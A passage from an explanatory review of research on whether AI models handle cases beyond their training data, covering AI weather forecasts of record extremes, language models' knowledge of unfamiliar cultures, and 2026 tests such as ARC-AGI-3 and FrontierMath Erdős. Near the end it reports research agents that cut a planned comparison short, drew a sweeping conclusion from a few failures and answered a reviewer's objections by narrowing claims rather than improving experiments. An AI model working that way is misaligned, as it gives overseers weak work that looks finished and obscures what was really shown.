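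They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts.

The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated their size. The error grew almost linearly with the amount by which an event exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. HRES had much less of this problem. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

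### The error of judging only events that turned out extreme

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the growing error doesn't prove this. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of all outcomes still possible. Such a forecast must look too low if researchers check it only on days that turned out to be extreme.

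Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 36 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The best forecast of the average is 36. If the record is 38, about 16% of such days will break it, and the average temperature on those days will be about 39.1. The forecast will then look 3.1 degrees too low, although it was as good as a forecast of the average can be. On days above 40 degrees, it will look 4.7 degrees too low. In general, the average error on the selected days is

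$$E[X - \mu \mid X > r] = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the forecast, σ the standard deviation and *r* the threshold. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the right of *z*. The error grows as the threshold rises, with no limit on what the model can predict. A forecast of 36 every time also never predicts a record, so a shortage of forecast records is to be expected too.

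Testing only on extreme days can also reward bad forecasts. Someone who forecasts 40 degrees every day will do well on the record hot days and badly on all the others, but those other days aren't in the test. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues checked for the dilemma. HRES still did better when they counted false alarms as well as missed records, and when they looked at events that both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast as records. Selection should also matter less in short forecasts, where the outcome is less uncertain, yet HRES had its largest advantage there. So selection weakens the argument based on the growing error but doesn't by itself explain why HRES did better.

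The choice of reference data may explain part of HRES's advantage on record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own estimate of the current weather, a common practice in the field. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. When they scored every two-day forecast against ERA5, all three AI models were more accurate than HRES on heat and cold records. When they scored every forecast against the HRES estimate instead, HRES was the most accurate. For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed records with either reference. The evidence for HRES's advantage is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

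### Forecasting a range of outcomes

An ensemble, a set of many slightly different forecasts, avoids the problem of averages. If 10 out of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on land weather in 2022.

Their scores include days without records, so both misses and false alarms count. The simplest is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the record falls and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower is better. To include the size of the event, they also used

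$$S = \int_u^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

where *u* is the record, *x* the observed value and *F*(*z*) the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*. The last term is 1 if the observed value is no higher than *z*, and 0 otherwise. The integral starts at the record, so it ignores errors about ordinary temperatures.

The table gives the reduction in this second score compared with IFS-ENS. "Far beyond the record" means two standard deviations beyond it, where the standard deviation measures how much that month's extreme varies from year to year.

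| | At the record, 2 days ahead | Far beyond the record, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat** | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% | 2 to 10% |
| **Cold** | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% | 9 to 17% |

In forecasts of record winds two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles improved on IFS-ENS by 16 to 19%. The fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse than IFS-ENS.

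The large improvement for extreme heat is less impressive than it looks, because IFS-ENS forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened, and an ensemble could beat it just by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases of such heat occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately. In those cases, WeatherNext 2, one of Google's models, did 18% worse than IFS-ENS on a score that covers the whole range of temperatures. The evidence is better for extreme cold, where all four AI ensembles improved on IFS-ENS in the cases that occurred, and WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the error.

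The results also depend on the reference data. With the HRES estimate as the reference, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the heat record, though they mostly regained it further above the record. Since the records come from ERA5, models trained on ERA5 may have an advantage over a physics-based model whose simulated climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

### Better tracks, weak winds

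The latest ensembles forecast a cyclone's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than IFS-ENS about 90% of the time. The full version of GenCast did so for 78% of the storms.

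Both AI ensembles tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while IFS-ENS stayed within about 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles still produced a realistic relationship between pressure and wind, with lower pressure accompanying stronger wind almost as consistently as in the reference data. Both models were trained first on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then on the HRES estimate, which has stronger winds, but their forecasts remained closer to ERA5.

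The training data may therefore cause much of the weakness. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained Google's WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather maps and the observed tracks and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The cyclone records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the maps. The model forecast wind strength more accurately than HAFS, a detailed physics-based model made for cyclones. Its forecasts of a cyclone's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble.

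This is the developers' own evaluation. Like the study by Chalumeau and colleagues, it covers cyclones in general and doesn't test storms stronger than any in the training data. Forecast winds that are too weak don't by themselves show that a model can't extrapolate, because the winds in its training maps may already have been too weak.

A combination of the two kinds of model can have the strengths of both. In an example from the review by Messori and colleagues, a detailed physics-based model gave useful forecasts of the 400 mm rainfall in North China in July 2023 up to three days ahead. When it took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather instead of another physics-based model, its forecasts were useful up to 8.5 days ahead.

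### Which claims survive?

AI models can forecast events that exceed a local record. GraphCast and AIFS did so for Dubai, and the AI ensembles gave useful probabilities of new heat and cold records. The "soft upper limit" that Zhang and colleagues describe therefore does not always keep forecasts at or below the local record.

The claim that physics-based models forecast records better than AI models is best supported for the strength of record winds in single forecasts. For temperature, the result depends on the reference data and on whether the comparison uses single forecasts or ensembles. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast records better, but only a few of the studies covered records, and nearly all of those tested single forecasts. The review left out preprints, including the two that report better results for AI ensembles.

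None of this shows that a model can forecast an event stronger than any of its kind in the training data. Most record tests can't settle the question, because a local record may have equals elsewhere in that data. A temperature of 38 degrees may be unprecedented in one town and common in another. Zhang and colleagues defined records by month, so a new January record may even be an ordinary May temperature in the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that their own records may also have such equals.

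Of these studies, only the cyclone experiment removed every stronger example worldwide before training, and its model failed to forecast the stronger storms. The experiment tested one older model that gives single forecasts. Repeating it with an AI ensemble would show whether the failure comes from the missing storms alone or partly from how that model learned.

### Can generated storms fill the gap?

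If a model needs examples of the strongest storms, giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help when the data contain none. Researchers could try to generate examples with AI, but Sun and colleagues note that generative models have not yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond those in their own training data. AI climate models have a similar limitation. They can simulate thousands of years of weather with little computing power, but if they can't produce storms stronger than those they learned from, a longer simulation won't show how often such storms occur.

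Physics-based models are a more promising source. Researchers can use rare-event sampling to avoid waiting centuries for a rare storm. They start many simulations, stop those that are unlikely to lead to an extreme, and make slightly altered copies of those that might. A fast AI model can help choose which to continue. This method has produced rare extremes, including some unprecedented in the historical record.

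Other methods build a strong cyclone directly from physical theory. The cyclone then has to fit into a map of the global atmosphere, and if it doesn't match the surrounding winds, the network could make unphysical forecasts. Nobody has yet worked out how to fit the cyclone in properly.

There is much less evidence that training on generated storms improves forecasts of real ones. Zhang and colleagues write that the approach has shown promise, citing FourCastNet, which forecast cyclones better when its training data included strong ones. But those strong cyclones came from the historical archive, so the result doesn't show that simulated ones can replace them. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested.

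Researchers could run a direct test by extending the cyclone experiment. They could add simulated Category 3–5 cyclones to the training set that has none, retrain FourCastNet, and compare its forecasts of the same 20 storms with those of the models trained on real Category 3–5 cyclones.

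## Can a model infer the customs of a culture it has read little about?

What a model has learned about one culture may help it infer a neighbouring culture's customs, but it may also mislead the model, because customs don't follow universal laws. A weather model, by contrast, can apply what it learned from storms elsewhere to Dubai because air obeys the same physical laws everywhere.

### Money at weddings

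In both China and Japan, wedding guests give the couple money in an envelope. Suppose a model has read a lot about Chinese weddings and almost nothing about Japanese ones, and a user asks what to give at a wedding in Osaka.

Japan shares part of the Chinese custom: how much wedding guests give depends on their relationship to the couple. In China, guests give more the closer they are to the couple, according to The World of Chinese's *The TWOC Guide to Wedding Gifts* (2017). In Japan, relatives, colleagues and bosses may give more than other guests, according to Stripes Okinawa. A model could reasonably guess that closer guests give more in a country it has never read about, because people in many cultures give more to those they are close to.

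The choice of number doesn't carry over. By Chinese custom, even sums are better, so 200 yuan is preferable to 300. Singapore's National Library Board links the preference to a saying that good things come in pairs. Japanese wedding guests traditionally avoid even sums. Nippon.com's guide *“Shūgi” and “Kōden”* explains that an even number divides in two, which suggests the couple will split up. A guest who wants to give 20,000 yen can use one note of 10,000 and two of 5,000, so that at least the number of notes is odd. The guide traces the Japanese preference for odd numbers to ancient Chinese ideas about luck, so the two customs differ despite a shared origin.

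Knowing the reasons behind a custom wouldn't help the model much, because an even sum can stand for a pair or for a split. The meaning a culture chose is arbitrary, so a model has to read about it. If a neighbouring culture reverses the Chinese rule, a model that copied the rule would always be wrong, which is worse than guessing at random and being right half the time.

A model that knew about the reversal could still go wrong by applying it too widely. Chinese tradition associates odd sums with funerals:

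| | Wedding | Funeral |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Even | Odd |
| **Japan** | Odd | ? |

The missing answer seems to be "odd". According to the Japanese guide, odd first digits are usual for money gifts in general, and people object to even ones especially at weddings. If Japan always did the opposite of China, the answer would be "even" instead. The other three cells don't determine the answer because the difference between the countries depends on the occasion.

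Related facts can sometimes help a model predict that a custom is reversed in another culture. The Mandarin word for nine sounds like a word for "long-lasting", so a wedding guest in China may give 299 yuan instead of 300. In Japanese, nine can sound like "suffering", so guests avoid it. Four sounds like "death" in both languages. If a model knows that people in the region judge numbers by their sound, and knows how Japanese numbers sound, it can work out by triangulation that nine is a bad choice at a Japanese wedding, even though it is a good one at a Chinese wedding.

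### How large are the gaps between cultures?

Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, gave eight models questions whose answers differ between countries, such as the colour of a traditional wedding dress. The questions had four options on average, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4, the best model overall, got these results:

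| Language of the question | United States | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 81% | 85% | 81% | 44% | 53% |
| **Chinese, Hindi, Farsi or Swahili** | – | 89% | 70% | 51% | 45% |

Asking questions in the local language improved GPT-4's answers about China and Iran but worsened its answers about India and Kenya. Most of the other models did better in English. A translation program produced the questions in the other languages, so clumsy wording may explain some of the lower scores. On another task, GPT-4 had to name the country that a sentence described. It recognised Kenya 45% of the time in English and 61% in Swahili.

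Those models are now old, but newer tests still show gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The gap was much smaller in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a competition based on BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 77% for Ethiopia and 80% for Azerbaijan, compared with 95% for the United States and 97% for Britain. The two best entries scored about 98% overall and more than 96% for Ethiopia.

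The format makes these questions easier. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, which describes one of the entries, says that the questions are in English and that the four options represent different countries. If three of the options come from Britain, Mexico and China, a model that recognises those three can pick the Ethiopian answer without knowing anything about Ethiopia. This method doesn't work in the competition's short-answer track, where answers are in the local language. Leaked answers could also explain the near-perfect scores, which are for the first version of BLEnD. That version has been public since 2024, so its answers may have reached some of the systems even though the organisers supplied no training data.

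CulturalBench, another benchmark, has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reports that people scored 92.4% on it, while models scored between 28.7% and 61.5%. Models had particular trouble with questions that have several correct answers, so part of the gap may come from the question format.

*MSQA* (2026) used questions written from local sources in 11 languages instead of translated ones, and found large gaps in local knowledge. It warns that a model can write a language fluently without knowing much about its speakers' culture. Knowing a custom also differs from applying it, and *CulturALL* (2026) describes how newer benchmarks have moved from isolated facts to concrete situations, such as a social encounter in which the model has to use what it knows.

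### English or the local language?

A model may know a custom but fail to understand a question about it in the local language. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cultural knowledge from language ability in about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions and questions about local culture, both kinds in English and in the local language.

To compare questions of different difficulty, they estimated an ability θ for each model, type of question and language. The chance of a correct answer to a question of difficulty *b* is

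$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Models answered general questions better in English than in the local language, for every model and language shown in the main results. Their ability was lower by 0.79 on average in the local language. For a question that a model would answer correctly 50% of the time in English, a drop of that size would reduce the rate to 31%.

Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the effect of language on general questions from its effect on cultural ones:

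$$K = (\theta_{\text{culture, local}} - \theta_{\text{culture, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}})$$

This formula measures the interaction between the language and the type of question. If *K* is positive, the local language helps with cultural questions more than the model's general command of that language would suggest. *K* was positive in 98% of cases.

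| Languages, from least to most online text and other resources | Local minus English, general questions | Local minus English, cultural questions | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

A low score in Telugu therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge of Telugu culture. It may have the knowledge but handle the language too poorly to use it. For most of these languages, asking cultural questions in English still works as well or better. Chinese and French are the clearest exceptions.

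The direction of translation may account for part of *K*. The general questions were originally in English, and the cultural ones were originally in the local language. If translation makes a question harder to understand, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on cultural ones. Both effects raise *K*, even if the model knows the same facts in both languages. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and kept only good ones, which should reduce the problem. But a correct translation can still lose a local name that would have helped the model find the answer.

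### Tracing answers to training documents

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examines where a model's statements about cultures come from. The study used OLMo-7B because its training text is public and searchable. For each of 110 cultures, the model completed sentences about what a neighbour from that culture probably eats at dinner or is wearing. It wrote 300 completions per culture for each topic, and a second model extracted the foods and garments.

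The team then searched the training text for documents that tied an item to a culture. In the main case, a document counted if it mentioned both close enough together for the model to process them at once, and named that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. The score for each pair was

$$C = \frac{\text{documents that tie the item to the culture}}{\text{documents that mention the item}}$$

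They classed an item as memorised for a culture if its score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures the model had linked with that item. Biryani passed this test for India, while roast turkey didn't stand out for any culture. (For items linked with five cultures or fewer, they used a simpler rule.)

Of the distinct foods the model named, 46% were memorised for some culture, as were 26% of the garments. But the model seldom used them. Most of its responses consisted of generic items that it gave for at least half of all cultures:

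| Share of responses | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as chicken or jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorised for another culture | 11% | 4% |
| Vaguer versions of memorised items, such as "gown" for the Vietnamese ao dai | 5% | 3% |
| Memorised for the right culture | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Individual cultures varied widely around the averages. Memorised foods made up 42.2% of the responses for Mexico and none for Trinidad. For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model had no memorised garments. Cultures that appeared in more documents generally had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly).

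When the model borrowed an item, it usually took it from a culture with more documents and gave it to one with fewer. For example, it assigned Japanese kimonos to Koreans. Other borrowed items were correct, such as biryani for Pakistan and the hijab for Saudi Arabia. Li and colleagues counted these as borrowed because the documents linked biryani more strongly to India and the hijab more strongly to Iran. The model therefore takes the same step, borrowing from a neighbour, whether the answer is right or wrong, as with Chinese and Japanese wedding money.

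Generic answers aren't necessarily wrong either, since the prompts called for probable answers rather than distinctive ones, and a neighbour from almost anywhere may well be wearing jeans. OLMo-7B is also small and old, and a better model might give more detail about Trinidad. But in this study, when the model had few training documents about a culture, it fell back on common items and on better-documented neighbouring cultures.

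### Twelve examples from another culture

If knowledge of one culture helps with another, a few examples from a well-documented country could improve a model's answers about a poorly documented one. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, using about 3,200 statements on daily life in 13 Arab countries. Each statement has one right ending and two wrong ones. In one statement, a mother prepares a dessert as a good omen, and the model has to choose between date cookies, drinks and khfaf, an Algerian sweet.

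The researchers gave each model 12 examples from one country, one for each topic, and tested it on all 13 countries. They also tried examples from the United States and from Aceh and Papua, two regions at opposite ends of Indonesia. In one test, the model saw three options and picked one. In the other, called completion, a program checked which of the three endings the model assigned the highest probability and counted that as its answer. Guessing would score about 33% on both tests.

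The results for Qwen-2.5-7B with the examples in its prompt were:

| Source of the 12 examples | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 32.9% |
| One Arab country (average of 13) | 69.3% | 35.8% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| United States | 68.7% | 35.0% |

On multiple choice, examples from Papua helped as much as Arab ones. On completion, Arab examples helped most, but only by about one percentage point. With roughly 2,900 test questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 35% by about 0.9 points. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen on the examples with DITTO, a method that trains a model to prefer the given examples to its own outputs, American examples gave a higher completion score than Arab ones (34.5% versus 33.2%). The evidence that nearby cultures help more with completion is therefore weak.

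### Cultural knowledge or the form of the test?

The gain of 17 points on multiple choice could mean that Qwen applied what it learned about one culture to another. It could also mean that Qwen had already learned many of the answers, and the examples taught it how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The size of the gain favours the second explanation. Twelve statements about Papua can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about weddings, idioms and farming in the Arab world. Another model, Gemma-2-9B, scored 34.6% without examples, barely better than guessing, and about 68% after fine-tuning on 12 statements from Jordan. It must have learned most of what it needed for those answers in pretraining.

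The models also ended up with similar scores. ALLaM and SILMA, two models built for Arabic, scored 70 to 71% without any examples, and fine-tuning hardly changed this. Qwen rose to about the same level and stayed there. Its average was 69.2% after fine-tuning on 12 examples and 70.7% after fine-tuning on 100, though the test questions differed slightly. Its completion score didn't rise. If examples supplied cultural knowledge, 100 of them should have helped more.

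The detailed results for Qwen support the same conclusion. With examples in the prompt, every country except Egypt and Morocco gained more from some other country's examples than from its own. For those two, their own examples tied for the best. Yemen's score rose by 2.8 points with Yemeni examples and by 11.2 with examples from the United Arab Emirates. Libya's score rose by at least 18 points whichever Arab country the examples came from. On multiple choice, the distance between two countries' capitals had almost no relation to how much one country's examples helped the other.

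Cultural knowledge does not easily explain ALLaM's results. Its multiple-choice score fell from 69.9% to 55.0% on average when the prompt included Arab examples, but rose to 71.2% with examples from Papua.

Almheiri and colleagues instead argue that cultural knowledge transfers. They point out that 7 of the 12 American examples didn't conflict with Arab values and so may have expressed customs that both cultures share. Examples from more similar countries helped Qwen and Gemma slightly more on multiple choice, but they helped the two Arabic models less. With examples in the prompt, Qwen also gained more on family relationships (15.5 points) than on idioms (4.8 points). This could be because family customs share more structure across cultures than idioms do, or because Qwen already knew more about Arab families than about Arab idioms.

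The examples may have taught Qwen more than the question format but less than knowledge of customs, such as a habit of choosing the traditional option over the one usual in the West. To find out, researchers could use 12 multiple-choice arithmetic questions in the same layout as the examples instead. If Qwen still reached 70% on Arab culture, the gain would have nothing to do with customs. If it didn't, they could try cultural questions with the wrong answers marked as right. For now, the study is better evidence that a model can fail to use what it knows than that it can infer one culture's customs from another's.

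### Four causes of failure

The best-supported cause is a shortage of documents. Li and colleagues found that the number of documents about a culture correlated with the number of items the model had memorised for it. They also cite research on how models forget during pretraining. A model keeps a fact only if the fact recurs before it fades, and facts about rarely mentioned cultures recur too seldom. This evidence is correlational, because Li and colleagues didn't delete documents about Mexico and retrain the model, as other researchers did with grammatical patterns.

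Many of the documents may also come from outsiders, who write about what strikes them as unusual. OLMo-7B learned mostly from English text, which for many of the 110 cultures means text by foreigners. When Li and colleagues looked for common topics in documents that mention the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia, they found words such as "rights", "government" and "politics", which suggests news reports more than descriptions of what people wear at home. If insiders write mostly in their own language, that could also explain the advantage of local languages that Zhang and colleagues found. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared a model trained on insiders' accounts with one trained on outsiders'.

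Some customs are so ordinary that people who follow them don't write them down. Shen and colleagues describe common sense as "often unspoken and unwritten", because speakers assume that others share it. A custom can also be well recorded but missing from a model's training data, as with gifts of money at Chinese weddings. Someone notes every guest's gift at the reception, and most families keep books of what they have given and received. The World of Chinese advises guests to consult these books or ask their parents, who know the going rate in their home town, but little of this information reaches the web.

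Writing for outsiders can partly make up for what insiders leave unsaid, because outsiders need the obvious explained. Stripes Okinawa, for example, gives typical sums for readers who are not from Japan and might not know them. A model trained only on text that Japanese people wrote for each other might have fewer such explanations to learn from.

Finally, a model may have learned a custom and still give the answer of a dominant culture, much as models gave the familiar answer to the earlier riddles. In OLMo-7B's training text, nearly all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. The more a generic garment outnumbered the memorised ones, the more cultures the model assigned it to. The dominant culture can also be non-Western, as Japan was for Korean clothing.

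The default also affects statements that are true everywhere. Shen and colleagues found that models tended to link general common sense, such as that lemons are sour, with a few dominant countries. The models also confirmed such statements less reliably when they mentioned a particular culture. Missing documents can't explain this, since the models had learned that lemons are sour, and that is true in Kenya too.

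### What local data and retrieval change

Training on local text seems to help, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from cultural knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models built in the United Arab Emirates did much better on Arab culture in Arabic than in English, by 0.94 on the ability scale, while the average difference across all models was slightly negative. *K* was also larger for Chinese models in Chinese and for French models in French. The amount of text available in a language didn't predict *K*. The developers of these local models may have used more local text, but they also differed from American companies in other choices they made.

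The Arabic models in the study by Almheiri and colleagues started about 19 points ahead of Qwen on multiple choice. Qwen closed most or all of that gap with 12 examples from Papua. Much of the Arabic models' lead therefore probably came from handling the questions better. On completion, ALLaM started at 36.4% and Qwen at 32.9%, so ALLaM may also have had a small advantage in knowledge.

*MSQA* found that retrieval often helped only a little. The retrieval system in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* scored 55% on the Ethiopian multiple-choice questions, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1. Its underlying model may have been weaker than GPT-4.1, so the gap doesn't show that retrieval made its answers worse.

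Asking in the local language is easy to try, and the results above suggest it is most likely to help with languages that have plenty of text, such as Chinese and French, and with models built where people speak the language. For Telugu or Nepali, the model's weaker command of the language usually cancels the benefit.

### Customs within one country

Customs often vary within a country. According to Stripes Okinawa, the average wedding gift is about 10,000 yen in Okinawa and 30,000 yen on the Japanese mainland. According to The World of Chinese, guests in richer cities give more, and the preference for even numbers doesn't hold in every region. Some Chinese communities favour odd sums at weddings for the same reason people do in Japan, which is that odd sums are hard to divide.

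Regional variation makes inference harder. A model that has read plenty about Japan, but mostly about Tokyo, may tell a guest in Okinawa to give three times the usual amount there. Region is another factor, and it may interact with the others. A colleague in Okinawa may be expected to give 30,000 yen, about as much as an average guest on the mainland.

Benchmarks with a single correct answer per country can't detect such errors, and may even mark the right local answer wrong. The Arab benchmark treats 13 countries separately rather than as one culture, but customs also vary by region and social class within each country. When customs differ this much, a model can often do better by asking where the wedding is than by guessing from the country alone.

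## How do the strongest models of 2026 fare on tasks built to be new?

The deletion experiments used small models, and outsiders can't repeat them with the strongest ones. Testers instead use tasks that can't have been in the training data, such as newly invented games and unanswered research questions. Other researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, so every later idea is new to the models.

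### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a collection of simple games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, then sees what changed. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy. *Schema* (2026) describes later levels as recombining the game's rules into harder puzzles.

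*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its designers tried to make each game new. They allowed only a few basic ideas, such as lasting objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals, and they banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To compare two games, they checked whether one program could solve both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They also published only 25 of the 135 games. The 110 private games are harder and mostly follow different rules, so studying the public ones is of limited help to developers.

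Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it the first time they saw it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns

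$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, so finishing only the first level at human speed earns 6.7%. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50%. It must have failed most of even the introductory levels or needed far too many actions.

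### Two scores for the same model

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on 55 of the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

The setups differ in the harness, the program that passes each picture to the model, sends the model's action to the game and controls what the model keeps for the next turn. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

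| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 0.50% from March should be compared with 62.7%, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions. Comparing 0.50% with 99.9% mixes the improvement in the models with the effect of the harness, and older models also do better when they keep their reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. Yet many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI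 number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same.

The Standard harness isn't the fairer test for every purpose, because a model in it has to write down whatever it will need later, while people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize now reports both scores but believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with notes alone.

The score also depends on how many actions Astra uses, so 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved. Astra would get that score if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. If it matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game and failed the last, it would score 66.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels.

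Systems without a frontier model still do much worse. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 out of 100 on hidden games in the official competition. Competitors have nine hours and no internet connection, so they can't use a model like Astra.

### Open problems in mathematics

Nobody knows the solution to an open mathematical problem, whereas a game's designers know how to win it. In August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the open conjectures Paul Erdős had posed or studied. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

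Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet connection, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). That score is low, but solving two is a substantial achievement because Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

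The fixed list matters because companies usually announce only their successes. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and hadn't disclosed how many.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. AI can therefore solve more than 2 of the 68, but 17 of 68 can't be used as its success rate, because the other attempts had different budgets and nobody has published a full count of the failures. None of the tested models had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions.

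### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on questions whose answers no program can check. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments.

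The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but the agents tested them poorly. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example".

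The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in up to 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all of the failures recurred.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Both models are older than Astra. The study is still useful because it separates running experiments, which the agents did well, from judging what the experiments show.

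### Models that have read nothing recent

As described earlier, telling a modern model to ignore later events doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that the problem is worst when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

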